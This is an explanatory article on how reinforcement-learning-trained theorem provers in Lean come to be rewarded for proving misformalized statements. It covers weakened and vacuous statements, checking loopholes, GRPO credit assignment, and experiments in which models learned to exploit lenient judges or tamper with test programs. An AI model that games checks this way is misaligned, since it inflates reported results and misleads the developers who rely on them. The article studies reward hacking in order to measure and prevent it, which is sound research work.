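# Neural theorem provers that exploit wrongly formalized statements under reinforcement learning

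## Formal statements, proof checkers and the ways a statement can be wrong

A neural theorem prover is a machine-learning model, today usually a large language model, that writes mathematical proofs in a language a computer can check. Developers train many of these provers by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, a checking program accepts or rejects the proof, and training makes whatever led to acceptance more likely. The checking program reliably determines whether the proof establishes the formal theorem, but not whether that theorem matches the intended problem. People and, increasingly, other models translate the problems from ordinary mathematical prose into the formal language, and they make mistakes. A prover can then be rewarded for proving something much easier than the intended problem, or something with no content.

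### Lean, its kernel and "sorry"

Most recent provers write in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant (software for stating theorems and checking their proofs). Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq) are other proof assistants. Lean has a large general library called Mathlib, so a prover seldom has to start from basic logic. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (Yang, Poesia and colleagues, 2024) gives the library's size as 161,483 theorems and 82,847 definitions.

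A theorem in Lean consists of a formal statement followed by a proof. Take the fact that no positive whole numbers satisfy a³ + b³ = c³, the first case of Fermat's Last Theorem. A faithful formal statement, one that means the same as the informal problem, is this:

```lean
theorem cubes (a b c : ℕ) (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) (hc : 0 < c) :
    a ^ 3 + b ^ 3 ≠ c ^ 3 := by
  sorry
```

The first line declares three natural numbers (ℕ). Lean's natural numbers begin at 0, so three hypotheses, labelled ha, hb and hc, require each to be positive. The conclusion comes after the colon, and the proof goes after `:=`.

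This takes substantial work to prove. Mathlib's proof, outlined in *Fermat Last Theorem in the case n = 3*, handles one case with remainders modulo 9. For the other case, it uses a larger number system that contains a complex cube root of 1, and shows that any solution there would yield another in which a certain prime divides c fewer times. This cannot repeat forever, so no solution exists.

A person or model normally writes a proof as a series of commands called tactics. Each tactic replaces the current goal with simpler goals, until none are left. Running the tactics produces an explicit proof object, which Lean passes to the kernel, a small program that implements the rules of Lean's logic and little else. In this logic a statement is a type and a proof is an expression of that type, so checking a proof amounts to type checking, as in a programming language. According to Lean's *Frequently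 Asked Questions*, the system's soundness does not depend on the tactics being correct. A faulty tactic may build a bad proof object, but the kernel should reject it.

The word `sorry` in the example is a placeholder for a missing proof. It closes any goal, and Lean compiles the file with a warning. Lean turns `sorry` into an axiom called `sorryAx`, which can be found with the command `#print axioms`. This command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and a finished proof should show at most Lean's three standard axioms. Benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems) and training sets usually contain statements that end in `sorry`, which the prover must replace with a proof.

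### What acceptance guarantees

Once the kernel has accepted a proof of `cubes` and the list of axioms is clean, the inequality holds for all natural numbers that meet the three hypotheses, no matter who or what wrote the proof. The kernel establishes nothing about the English sentence "no positive whole numbers satisfy a³ + b³ = c³", because that sentence is not part of its input. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* states that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended statement". The manual's strictest procedure uses a tool called comparator, which builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, compares its statement with a trusted copy and can run several independently written kernels. Even then, the manual assumes that the trusted copy contains no human error.

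A person has to read the formal statement, because its name doesn't guarantee its meaning. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anybody can write down a complicated formula, call it TheRiemannHypothesis and prove it. Reading the statement is harder than it sounds, because a small change, such as a different number system, can make a difficult theorem trivial. Mathlib's *Statement of Fermat's Last Theorem* defines a version for general number systems and a relaxed variant that tolerates certain solutions. The two are equivalent over the natural numbers, but the relaxed variant holds trivially over a field, such as the rational numbers. Somebody who wanted the theorem for rational numbers and picked the relaxed variant would have a proof within minutes, but not of the theorem they wanted.

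### Three wrong versions of the cubes

*Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper on a Google DeepMind collection of research problems in Lean, uses "misformalization" for a formal statement that does not faithfully capture the intended one. Here are three misformalized versions of the statement about cubes. Lean compiles all three with no warnings except the one about `sorry`.

```lean
theorem cubes_false (a b c : ℕ) :
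    a ^ 3 + b ^ 3 ≠ c ^ 3 := by sorry

theorem cubes_weak (a b c : ℕ) (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) (hc : 0 < c)
    (h : c ≤ a) : a ^ 3 + b ^ 3 ≠ c ^ 3 := by sorry

theorem cubes_vacuous (a b c : ℕ) (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) (hc : 0 < c)
    (h₁ : c < a) (h₂ : a < c) : a ^ 3 + b ^ 3 ≠ c ^ 3 := by sorry
```

`cubes_false` lacks the positivity hypotheses, so 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample and the statement has no valid proof. A prover earns no reward from such a statement unless training also rewards disproofs.

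`cubes_weak` is a weakened statement. It is true, but the extra assumption c ≤ a makes it easier than the intended problem. The entire proof is that c ≤ a implies c³ ≤ a³, and b³ is at least 1, so a³ + b³ is larger than c³. Any solution of a³ + b³ = c³ would need c > a, so the assumption excludes exactly the cases that made the theorem hard.

`cubes_vacuous` assumes both c < a and a < c. Together these imply c < c, which is impossible, and any conclusion follows from a contradiction. The Lean proof is the single expression `absurd h₁ (lt_asymm h₂)`. It doesn't use the cubes, and it would also prove that a³ + b³ = c³. A statement whose hypotheses contradict one another is called vacuous.

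Contradictory hypotheses can enter a formal statement by accident, and they are hard to spot. One problem in the FormalMATH benchmark concerns a sequence in which, for every positive integer n, the terms a_d over all divisors d of n add up to 2ⁿ; the task is to prove that n divides a_n. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026), an audit of five Lean benchmarks, notes that the formal version lets n be 0. Mathlib defines the set of divisors of 0 as empty, so the sum at n = 0 is 0, whereas 2⁰ is 1. The hypothesis therefore implies 0 = 1, which makes the theorem provable in one line. An early version of a problem in the CombiBench benchmark also mishandled zero. It expressed "N is the smallest period" as "no number below N is a period", which is false for every positive N because every sequence repeats itself after zero steps.

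### Where the errors come from

Missing hypotheses are the most familiar source of wrong statements. Dropping a hypothesis makes a theorem stronger, as in `cubes_false`, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues class missing hypotheses among omissions that leave a statement weaker and so easier to prove. Adding a hypothesis or dropping part of the conclusion makes a theorem weaker. In their example of a dropped conclusion, an Olympiad problem asks for a proof of an inequality and then for the cases of equality, but the formal statement in the benchmark miniF2F includes only the inequality. Their main example of a missing hypothesis is a textbook exercise on linear maps whose formal version omits the condition that the space is finite-dimensional. The result is true without this condition if one assumes the axiom of choice, which Mathlib uses freely, although they hold that the condition is needed.

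A formal statement can also add conditions that are not in the original problem and that oversimplify it, as `cubes_weak` does. *CriticLean* (2025) lists this among the typical faults of machine translation.

The wrong number type can be as damaging. If a, b and c are positive real numbers, the cubes theorem is false, for example when a and b are 1 and c is the cube root of 2. Using natural numbers where the problem needs integers or reals can also change a statement's meaning, because Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Rearranging the theorem's conclusion into c³ − a³ − b³ ≠ 0 is harmless on paper, but over ℕ in Lean it makes the statement false. When all three numbers are 1, the left side is 1 − 1 − 1, which Lean evaluates to 0.

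Ammanamanchi and colleagues found an example in FormalMATH. The problem compares the set M of numbers a² + 1 with the set N of numbers b² − 4b + 5, for positive integers a and b, and the correct answer is that M lies strictly inside N. The formal statement uses natural numbers, where subtraction stops at 0, so b² − 4b becomes 0 for every b up to 4. N therefore loses the elements 1 and 2 and begins at 5, while M still contains 2. This puts N strictly inside M, which makes the formal statement false.

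Lean has a similar convention for division and defines x/0 as 0, although mathematicians leave it undefined. This spares users from proving at each step that a denominator is not zero, and Lean's developers point out that ordinary mathematics never divides by zero anyway. Their argument works better for proofs than for statements, because a translator who forgets to exclude zero gets a different theorem and no error message. For example, "x/x = 1 for every real x" is false in Lean, and the equation 1/x = 0 has the solution x = 0.

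The most trivial errors are misplaced brackets. For example, the claim that a³ + b³ = c³ has no solution in positive integers becomes false if a³ + b³ is written as (a + b)³, because a = 1, b = 1, c = 2 is then a solution. A subtler error occurred in *Formal Conjectures*, in a problem of Paul Erdős where the question is whether the upper limit of f(n)/n is infinite. A misplaced closing bracket put "= ∞" inside the limit, so the formal version was true only if f(n)/n was itself infinite for infinitely many n, which is impossible because a ratio of whole numbers is always finite.

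A theorem can look correct while depending on a faulty definition elsewhere in the file. The same collection once defined a polynomial with odd coefficients by requiring every coefficient to be odd, including the infinitely many zeros above the polynomial's degree, so no polynomial qualified. Of the 291 misformalizations that contributors had fixed there, 48% simply misrepresented the source and 35% came from misunderstandings of Lean's types and operators. Other errors originate in the source text, such as when a problem list omits "for sufficiently large N" because any specialist would assume it.

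*FormalRx* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sorts such errors into 28 types and notes that the arithmetic and bracket errors are easy to overlook because the code compiles. Compilation checks syntax and types, which are both correct in a misformalized statement.

### How provers get their problems and their reward

Training requires many formal statements, and human experts write them slowly, so researchers use autoformalization, the machine translation of mathematics from ordinary language into formal statements or proofs. Its characteristic failure is a translation that compiles but means something different from the original. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, consider this the failure most likely to go unnoticed and be counted as a success. Automated quality control does not reliably catch it. An automated judge passed the translation model Herald's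 output on 97.5% of the miniF2F test problems, while human reviewers passed 62.7%.

Given a stock of statements, there are two common ways to train a prover on them. In expert iteration, developers sample many proofs from the current model, keep those the checker accepts, train the model on them and repeat the round with the improved model. Reinforcement learning with a proof-checker reward adjusts the model according to a score for each attempt. For a formal statement S and an attempted proof P, the score is

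r(S, P) = 1 if the checker accepts P as a proof of S, and 0 otherwise.

The informal problem does not appear in this formula or in expert iteration, where acceptance decides what goes into the next round of training.

Developers report a prover's solve rate, the share of statements for which it has an accepted proof. This rate depends on how many attempts the prover gets. Pass@k counts a statement as solved if at least one of k attempts is accepted. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of this is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so a prover that succeeds on 2% of its attempts at a problem has a 48% chance of solving it at pass@32. A two-line proof of a wrongly formalized statement counts as much as a proof of the intended theorem.

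### Statement exploits and checking loopholes

Suppose a prover returns the short proof of `cubes_weak` and is rewarded for it. Every step of the proof is valid. This is a statement exploit, meaning an accepted proof that succeeds because the statement is wrong. The term doesn't imply intent, since the prover solved the formal problem it was given and may never have received the informal one.

Even when the statement is the faithful `cubes`, the software around the kernel may record a success for a file that contains no valid proof, which is a checking loophole. For example, the file might cite an earlier copy of the theorem that ends in `sorry`, in a setup that never inspects the axioms. Older versions of Lean had a bug in the `apply?` tactic that let a theorem skip the kernel with no error reported. Ammanamanchi and colleagues trace at least three published "proofs" by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2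 to this bug.

Both exploits appear in the training log as a reward of 1, but a second check distinguishes them. Comparator, run with several kernels, rejects the proof that uses `sorry`. It accepts the proof of `cubes_weak` every time when `cubes_weak` is the trusted statement. Stricter software therefore closes loopholes and careful review of the statements prevents statement exploits, but neither measure does both.

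A prover that can edit its surroundings may redefine a symbol, so that the theorem on the screen reads like `cubes` while the kernel checks something else. Although the proof does establish a wrong statement, this borderline case belongs with the loopholes, because the prover supplied that statement itself and the setup failed to compare it with the original. The comparator tool catches it. The rules of *Formal Conjectures* cover both kinds of failure. A proof must pass the kernel with no more than the three standard axioms, and tools such as comparator guard against tampering. When the proof settles an open conjecture, a person also inspects the statement.

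## How rewarding accepted proofs favours wrong statements

Weakened and vacuous statements are usually easier to prove than the problems they came from, so a prover solves a larger share of them. Developers who train on accepted proofs therefore train on a higher proportion of wrong statements than the original dataset contained. This happens even if the prover never learns to look for flaws. Whether it also learns to do so depends on how training assigns credit, and showing that it does requires different evidence.

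### Which proofs survive

Suppose that, of 100 formal statements, 80 are faithful, 10 are false and 10 are weakened or vacuous. This makes a fifth of them wrong, the lower bound that *DeepSeek-Prover* (2024) gives for its own filtered machine translations. Suppose also that the prover solves 20% of the faithful statements, none of the false ones and 80% of the weakened or vacuous ones.

| Statements | Number | Solve rate | Solved |
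|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 80 | 20% | 16 |
| False | 10 | 0% | 0 |
| Weakened or vacuous | 10 | 80% | 8 |
| All | 100 | 24% | 24 |

The developers would report a solve rate of 24%, although the prover solves only 20% of the correctly formalized statements. If they keep one proof per solved statement, a third of those proofs are of wrongly formalized statements.

In general, let f, w and x be the shares of faithful, weakened or vacuous, and false statements. Let s be the solve rate on faithful statements and t the rate on weakened or vacuous ones. Then:

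- reported rate: R = f·s + w·t
- error in the reported rate: R − s = w·(t − s) − x·s
- wrong share of the solved statements: w·t / (f·s + w·t)

In the second formula, weak statements raise the rate by w·(t − s), here 6 percentage points, and false statements lower it by x·s, here 2 points. These errors can cancel. If the prover improves until it solves half of the faithful statements and all of the weak ones, it solves 40% + 10% = 50% of all statements, which matches its solve rate on faithful statements. An accurate solve rate is therefore not evidence that the training data is clean, since a fifth of the retained proofs in this case still belong to wrong statements.

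The imbalance grows if developers keep every accepted proof instead of one per statement. Suppose the prover makes 32 attempts at each statement and finds 3 proofs for each of the 16 faithful statements it solves, but 25 for each of the 8 wrong ones. This gives 48 proofs of faithful statements and 200 of wrong ones. Removing duplicates would help, since many of the 200 are probably near copies of each other.

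Current systems repeat this selection on a large scale. *Goedel-Prover* (2025) starts from 1.78 million formal statements and adds each round's new proofs to the training data for the next version. *OProver* (2026) has about 1.5 million statements and 5.0 million accepted proofs, and keeps adding new ones. It also retrieves these proofs while it works on new problems, so a proof of a wrong statement can influence the prover without further training.

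A proof of a wrong statement can still be good training material. The proof of `cubes_weak`, for example, is correct and useful algebra. *DeepSeek-Prover* even trains on disproofs of mistranslated statements. The selection arithmetic shows which statements the prover trains on, but not what it learns from them.

### One success in eight

Expert iteration either keeps a proof or discards it. Reinforcement learning also weighs attempts against each other, most often through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, call the de facto standard for improving the reasoning of language models. For each formal statement, the model writes a group of attempts and receives a reward r of 1 or 0 for each. GRPO then computes the attempt's advantage:

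A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. To limit the change, GRPO stops rewarding further increases in an attempt's probability once it has grown by a set proportion, often 20%, and many versions also penalize the model for moving far from a reference model.

If Lean accepts a share p of the group, the mean reward is p and its variance is p(1 − p). Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives the two possible advantages from this:

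- accepted attempt: A = (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)) = √((1 − p)/p)
- rejected attempt: A = −p/√(p(1 − p)) = −√(p/(1 − p))

With one success in eight attempts, p is 1/8. The success gets an advantage of √7, or about +2.65, and each failure gets −√(1/7), or about −0.38. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no gradient to update the model.

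Training on a problem that is too hard to solve as intended, but solvable through its flaw, reinforces only the use of the flaw. Suppose the faithful `cubes` is too hard for a prover. All eight attempts fail, and the prover learns nothing. With `cubes_weak`, seven attempts pursue the intended argument and fail, while the eighth uses the assumption c ≤ a to finish in a few lines. The shortcut gets +2.65 and each of the other attempts gets −0.38. The update makes the shortcut more likely and the approach needed for the intended theorem slightly less likely.

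More detailed feedback from Lean doesn't correct this. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) add a separate reward for each tactic, because ordinary GRPO gives every token of an attempt the same advantage. Their scheme gives the maximum score to every tactic in an accepted proof, even when the proof exploits a wrongly formalized statement. In the example above, each tactic of the shortcut would earn an extra 1 − 1/8 = 0.875 on its first token.

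Limits on checking time and response length probably favour shortcuts too. Kim and Yun stop Lean after 15 seconds per attempt, and He and colleagues cut responses off at 512 tokens. These limits save computing time and exclude few of the proofs that small provers write, but a proof they do exclude is more likely to be a long argument than a one-line contradiction.

GRPO gives accepted exploits and genuine proofs of the same statement equal advantages. Suppose four of the eight attempts prove a flawed statement by the intended argument and a fifth uses the flaw. All five get an advantage of √(3/5), about 0.77. In Mroueh's idealized version of GRPO, the update multiplies the probability of every accepted attempt at a given problem by the same factor, so the ratio of exploits to genuine proofs stays the same. Exploits become more common mainly on problems where few other attempts earn a reward.

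Experiments with a different kind of checker support this. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small language model on mathematics problems, using other language models to judge its answers. Some judges accept worthless answers, such as a lone opening brace. The model rarely produced these by itself, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on data that contained some. They then trained it either on hard problems, which the original model solved in one or two of eight attempts, or on easy ones, which it solved in five to seven. It learned to exploit the judge in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of 12 on easy ones.

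The advantage for an accepted worthless answer was about 2.6 times as large on the hard problems. (Their formula uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the group size, so one success in eight gives +2.47 instead of +2.65.) The experiment supports the effect of difficulty but only partly models wrong statements, because a judge that accepts a brace may do so on most problems, whereas the short proof of `cubes_weak` works only for statements that contain its extra assumption.

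He and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter prover with GRPO on 9,600 Lean statements and compared how likely it was to write each accepted proof before and after training. Training mostly raised the probability of proofs that were already likely, and almost never that of the rarest ones. This effect, which they call rank bias, could slow exploitation, because an exploit that the prover finds only once in thousands of attempts may disappear again. Short, conventional exploits are less likely to disappear, because a model is usually more likely to write a particular one-line proof than a particular long one. To counter rank bias, they propose a larger reward for unlikely accepted proofs, but this would presumably help rare exploits as much as rare genuine proofs.

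### Choosing problems by difficulty

Groups in which every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds waste computing time, so developers try to avoid them, for example by choosing problems that the current prover solves some of the time. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows theoretically that problems of intermediate difficulty maximize a lower bound on how much the model improves. The GRPO formula also supports this choice. If p is the share of attempts that succeed, then p times the advantage of each success is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0 when all attempts fail or all succeed, 0.33 when one in eight succeeds and 0.5 when half succeed.

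Prover developers select statements by how often proof attempts succeed, but they do so in different ways. *Leanabell-Prover* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains on statements for which the prover found between 2 and 16 proofs in 32 attempts. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) translates problems into Lean with a public model and then selects those with pass rates from 1/8 to 1/2, which leaves 3,800 statements for one base prover and 1,700 for another. *EvolProver* (2025) filters by the success rate of a single attempt to keep problems that are challenging but solvable.

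All these rules depend only on how often Lean accepts a proof. They remove false statements, whose success rate is zero, and faithful statements that are still too hard for the prover. They keep a hard problem with a flaw that makes it easier to prove, provided the prover finds the flaw on some attempts. He and colleagues use a simpler filter that keeps only statements solved by an earlier, very compute-intensive search, about 10,000 of the roughly 140,000 machine-translated statements in a collection called Lean Workbook. Applied to the 100 statements above, a filter for solvability would raise the share of weakened or vacuous statements from 10% to a third.

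An upper limit on the success rate can reduce the problem by excluding statements whose flaw the prover finds in nearly every attempt. It is poor at removing statements whose flaw the prover finds only occasionally. Suppose 10 of the 16 solved faithful statements fall inside the chosen range. If 6 of the 8 solved weak statements do too, wrong statements make up 6/16, or 38%, of the training set, compared with 8/24, or 33%, without the filter. If only 2 do, they make up 2/12, or 17%. Without data on the success rates of flawed statements, nobody can say whether the filter raises or lowers the share of wrong statements in a given training run.

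If the selection is updated during training, a flawed statement enters the range when the prover first finds the flaw and leaves once the prover exploits it routinely. The prover therefore trains on any one flawed statement only temporarily. A faithful statement that the prover remains unable to prove never enters the range.

The order of problems and the number of attempts at each may also affect exploitation. In 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming tasks, *SimHack* (2026) found that moving from easy to hard problems made exploitation worse and that more attempts per problem made it start sooner. More attempts have this effect at least partly because a larger group of attempts is more likely to contain an exploit, just as pass@k rises with k. Developers use large groups because they also produce more genuine proofs of hard theorems.

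### Habits that could carry over

A memorized exploit is useful only if the same statement comes up again, as often happens in expert iteration because each round reuses the same collection. He et al. trained on each statement only once. In such a run, a proof of one flawed statement can affect the rest of training only if the prover learns something more general from it.

One such habit would be to search the hypotheses for a contradiction before working on the conclusion. Another would be to try degenerate cases, such as n = 0 or an empty set, that the translator may have failed to exclude. A prover could also learn to look for errors in statements that involve subtraction of natural numbers or division by zero. These habits would help on statements the prover has never seen, especially if one translation model produced the whole training set and makes the same mistakes throughout.

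Good provers also need to look for contradictions when a statement is correctly formalized, because many Lean tactics prove a goal by assuming its negation and deriving a contradiction. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the prover has to show that sin 2x = 7/25, given that sin(π/4 − x) = 3/5. The attempt fails with an error from Lean's arithmetic tactic, "failed to find a contradiction". One of the assumptions at that point is 50·cos x·sin x < 7, which negates part of the conclusion. The prover was correctly looking for a contradiction between the hypotheses and the negated conclusion.

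Proofs by cases also rely on contradictions, because some of the cases are usually impossible. Inductions begin with degenerate cases, and checking these cases is a sensible way to find out whether a statement is true. Penalizing such steps would make the prover worse at mathematics.

A proof is vacuous when the theorem's hypotheses contradict one another, regardless of the conclusion. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) tests for this by replacing the conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and compiling the proof again. If the proof still compiles, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses are contradictory. This test would flag the proof of `cubes_vacuous`, and it could also flag a proof whose contradiction is much harder to see.

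Mei and Douglas's own example, from a reference work on special functions, concerns the zeros of the Fresnel integral, a function from optics, in the quadrant of the complex plane where both coordinates are positive. The source lists these zeros by increasing absolute value, but the Lean statement assumes a list of all of them by increasing real part. No such list can exist, because some zeros have real parts arbitrarily close to 0, so there is no smallest one to start with. The proof compiled, and every language-model judge they tried accepted the translation; only their vacuity check caught the error.

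Mei and Douglas combine this check with a search for suspiciously trivial proofs. Expert review found that 8 of the 12 statements the combination flagged in a collection called RLM25 were false alarms. The check also misses weakened statements such as `cubes_weak`, whose proof does depend on the conclusion.

A habit should spread faster the more often the prover tries it and the more often it earns a reward. Before training, Lyu and colleagues multiplied these two rates for each worthless answer. In all 12 runs with exploitation, the model first exploited the answer with the highest product. The answer that the judge accepted most often came first in only 6. Suppose 5% of a prover's attempts begin with a search for contradictory hypotheses, and the search succeeds on 10% of statements. In a batch of 1,024 attempts, the size that Zhang and colleagues use, about five would earn a reward this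 way. On the other 90% of statements, the prover loses little by searching, because it can carry on with the proof when it finds no contradiction.

### How far exploitation can go

The share of exploitable statements limits how much a prover can gain from them. In the example, the prover already solves 8 of the 10 weakened or vacuous statements, so solving the other two would raise the reported rate only from 24% to 26%. A loophole in proof checking has no such limit, because it may work on any statement, including false ones, and can raise the reported rate to 100%.

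The cap on the solve rate is a poor guide to how much wrong statements influence training. On a harder collection, where the prover solves 2% of the 80 faithful statements but still 80% of the 10 weak ones, the expected number of solved statements is 1.6 + 8 = 9.6, and five-sixths of these are wrong. Exploits therefore matter most where genuine proofs are scarce, which is also where developers most want progress.

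The prover's role sets a second limit. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) notes that in neural theorem proving the formal statement is usually fixed and the model only searches for a proof. Such a prover can only find flaws that are already in the statement. If the statement is faithful and the checking setup is sound, the prover has nothing to exploit, however much it trains.

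*Rate or Fate?* (2026) models a checker that makes random errors and finds that training still drives out wrong answers, as long as the checker accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. This result doesn't extend to wrong statements, because their errors aren't random. The flaw in `cubes_weak`, for example, is there on every attempt, so the same shortcut always succeeds.

In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) argue that the model's ability to find and reproduce the error matters most. They describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which the checker accepted any answer that contained a certain word, and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When including the word worked only half the time, the model didn't adopt the trick.

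The closest parallel in the survey to wrong statements is an experiment by C. Zhang on programming problems with leaky tests, which let some incorrect programs pass. Each leak is specific to one problem, just as a flaw in a formal statement is specific to that statement. The leaks raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20, and the amount of wrongly rewarded code did not grow over 800 training steps.

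This is evidence against the prediction by Ammanamanchi and colleagues that "RL-trained provers will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward", at least if the prediction also covers flawed statements and not just loopholes in proof checking. Still, one experiment on short programs can't settle the question. If the flaws in a training set are all different, they probably behave like the leaky tests. But if a translation model repeats the same mistake in thousands of statements, a prover could exploit them all with a single habit, and the experiment with the magic word is the better comparison.

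### Telling learning from selection

Selection alone would produce many accepted proofs of wrong statements, so finding them doesn't show that the prover learned to exploit such statements. A prover can also benefit from a contradiction without training. *Prove What You Can* (2026) describes a system that translates short reasoning puzzles into logic and tries to prove each claim before trying its negation. In one stage the system changed 378 verdicts, 52 of them wrongly. In 41 of those 52, the translated premises contradicted one another, which made every claim provable, so the system labelled all 41 as true. Another 28 verdicts also had contradictory premises and were right only by luck.

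Showing that the prover learns to exploit flawed statements would require measuring how its behaviour changes with training. A natural test would use pairs of statements that the prover has not trained on, each with a flawed statement and its corrected version, such as `cubes_weak` and `cubes`. Researchers would run the prover on both versions before and after training, with the same number of attempts and the same secure checker. If selection is the only effect, the rate of exploits per attempt will stay the same.

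A higher solve rate on flawed statements after training would not be enough to show that training favours them, because training also makes provers better at ordinary mathematics. Testing the prover on corrected versions helps to detect this general improvement, but these may be so hard that even a much better prover fails on them. A fair test therefore also needs faithful statements that were about as easy as the flawed ones before training. The following invented solve rates show why.

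| | Flawed | Corrected | Easy and faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| After, if the prover is simply better | 60% | 12% | 60% |
| After, if it has learned to exploit flaws | 60% | 12% | 45% |

The flawed and corrected columns are identical in the last two rows. Only the results on easy faithful statements show that in one case the prover improved by 20 points on everything within its reach, while in the other it improved by 15 points more on flawed statements than on comparable faithful ones.

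The researchers would also have to determine which accepted proofs are exploits, since a prover may prove a weakened statement with an argument that also works for the original. For vacuous statements, they could use the placeholder test of Mei and Douglas. For weakened statements, they could check whether the proof still compiles with the corrected statement. The short proof of `cubes_weak` would fail this check because it uses an assumption that the corrected statement lacks. Someone would have to inspect the failures, since a change in notation can also break a sound proof.

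Comparing two finished models is a poor way to isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.4–0.8% of cases, while the related model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had much more reinforcement learning, did so in 12–16%. The tasks were identical, but all of the two models' training after the initial stage differed, so the paper does not treat the gap as a clean test of reinforcement learning. A better experiment would train two copies of one prover for equally long, one on the flawed statements and one on the corrected versions, then test both on the same new problems.

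*Countdown-Code* (2026) comes closer to the required design, though for programming. It measures exploitation in the original model, after fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning, using tasks the models had not trained on. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the rate rose from 3% in the original model to 38% after reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-8B, it was still 3% after fine-tuning and reached 17% after reinforcement learning. Models can therefore learn exploitation and carry it over to new tasks, but these models did it by tampering with a test program, which corresponds to a checking loophole. Taking the same measurements on flawed and corrected Lean statements would show whether provers also learn to exploit flawed statements.

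## Training on machine-translated problems, 2022 to early 2025

Developers trained provers on unchecked statements because checked ones were scarce. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's prover AlphaProof had about 3,500 training problems that people had formalized and about 1 million in ordinary language. To get more formal statements, developers used machine translation on the ordinary-language problems. They knew that many of the translations were wrong, and they built safeguards that work much better against some kinds of error than others.

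### Correct syntax was enough

In *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022), Wu, Jiang and colleagues used the language model Codex to translate 3,908 competition problems into Isabelle. They kept the 3,363 translations with correct syntax and trained a prover on them by expert iteration. The prover proved 782 statements in the first round and 1,011 in the second. Its solve rate on the miniF2F test problems rose from 29.9% to 35.2%.

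The 3,363 statements were checked only for syntax. The researchers reviewed a sample of 150 translations by hand and rated 38 (25.3%) as perfect. That share is probably a little high, because at least two of the translations they published as perfect are wrong. One problem asks for the 100th decimal digit of 1/7, and its translation assumes a natural number equal to 10¹⁰⁰/7. No such number exists, so the statement is vacuous. Another problem asks how far two friends walk together after they meet. Its translation adds the distances from their starting points to the destination and claims that the total is 5, when it is about 34.

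Codex also had flawed examples to imitate in its prompt. One concerns the inverse of 24 modulo 121, and its formal hypothesis is that every integer lies between 0 and 121 and is such an inverse. In another, the task is to find the minimum of x² − 6x + 13. The formal statement is weakened because it only requires a proof that the expression is at least 4, not that it ever equals 4.

### DeepSeek-Prover's two filters

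In May 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek applied the method to 869,659 problems from the web, mostly high-school and undergraduate competition problems in algebra and number theory. *DeepSeek-Prover* describes how a single model with 7 billion parameters translated the problems into Lean, filtered the results and searched for proofs. DeepSeek taught it to translate by fine-tuning it on Mathlib statements paired with English versions written by GPT-4.

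DeepSeek first filtered the statements by quality. The model graded each one on a scale from "excellent" to "poor", and DeepSeek dropped those with the two lowest grades, aiming to remove statements that were too simple. The prompt lists five criteria, including relevance to current research, links to other fields and innovativeness. It doesn't include the original problem, so a high grade is no evidence that the translation is faithful.

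The second filter removed statements with contradictory hypotheses. The model replaced the conclusion of each statement with `False` and tried to prove it. A proof of `False` meant that the hypotheses contradicted one another, so DeepSeek discarded the statement. One translated statement included the hypothesis that z² = −1 for every complex number z. The proof took one line, since setting z = 1 gives 1 = −1.

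This check finds only the contradictions that the model can derive when the check is run. The model may still find a missed contradiction during the main proof search, where it gets more attempts, and the resulting proof then counts as an ordinary success. The placeholder test of Mei and Douglas avoids this weakness because it examines the finished proof.

Finding a contradiction is also easier than correcting the statement that contains it. One of DeepSeek's problems gives a matrix whose first row contains arbitrary non-zero numbers a, b and c, calls its determinant D and asks for a proof that D² = 154. The translation assumed that the determinant has the same value D for all a, b and c, which is impossible because the determinant is −a + 25b − 11c. The filter caught this contradiction. The paper proposes a corrected version without the assumption, but that version is false, since a = b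 = c = 1 gives D = 13 and D² = 169. The English problem is itself defective, so no faithful translation of it can be proved.

The two filters left 712,073 statements. If at least 20% of these were wrong, as DeepSeek's estimate suggests, that would be more than 140,000. The estimate appears in a passage about computing time wasted on unprovable statements, so it probably refers mainly to false ones. Weakened statements would then add to the number of wrong statements.

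One of the paper's examples of a successful translation, which it calls "semantically faithful", is a weakened statement. The problem concerns two functions built from binomial coefficients, F and f. The translation states that for every n ≥ 2 there is a k such that, if f(k) = n(n − 1)/2, then there is an m such that, if F(m) = n(n − 1)/2, then m = k. Choosing any k and letting m be the same number makes the final "m = k" true whatever F and f are, so the statement has no mathematical content. The prover proved it with two automated tactics.

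### Proving the opposite

A prover wastes computing time on false statements because it uses up all its attempts on them. DeepSeek therefore ran two searches in parallel for each statement, one for a proof and one for a proof of its negation, and stopped both as soon as either succeeded.

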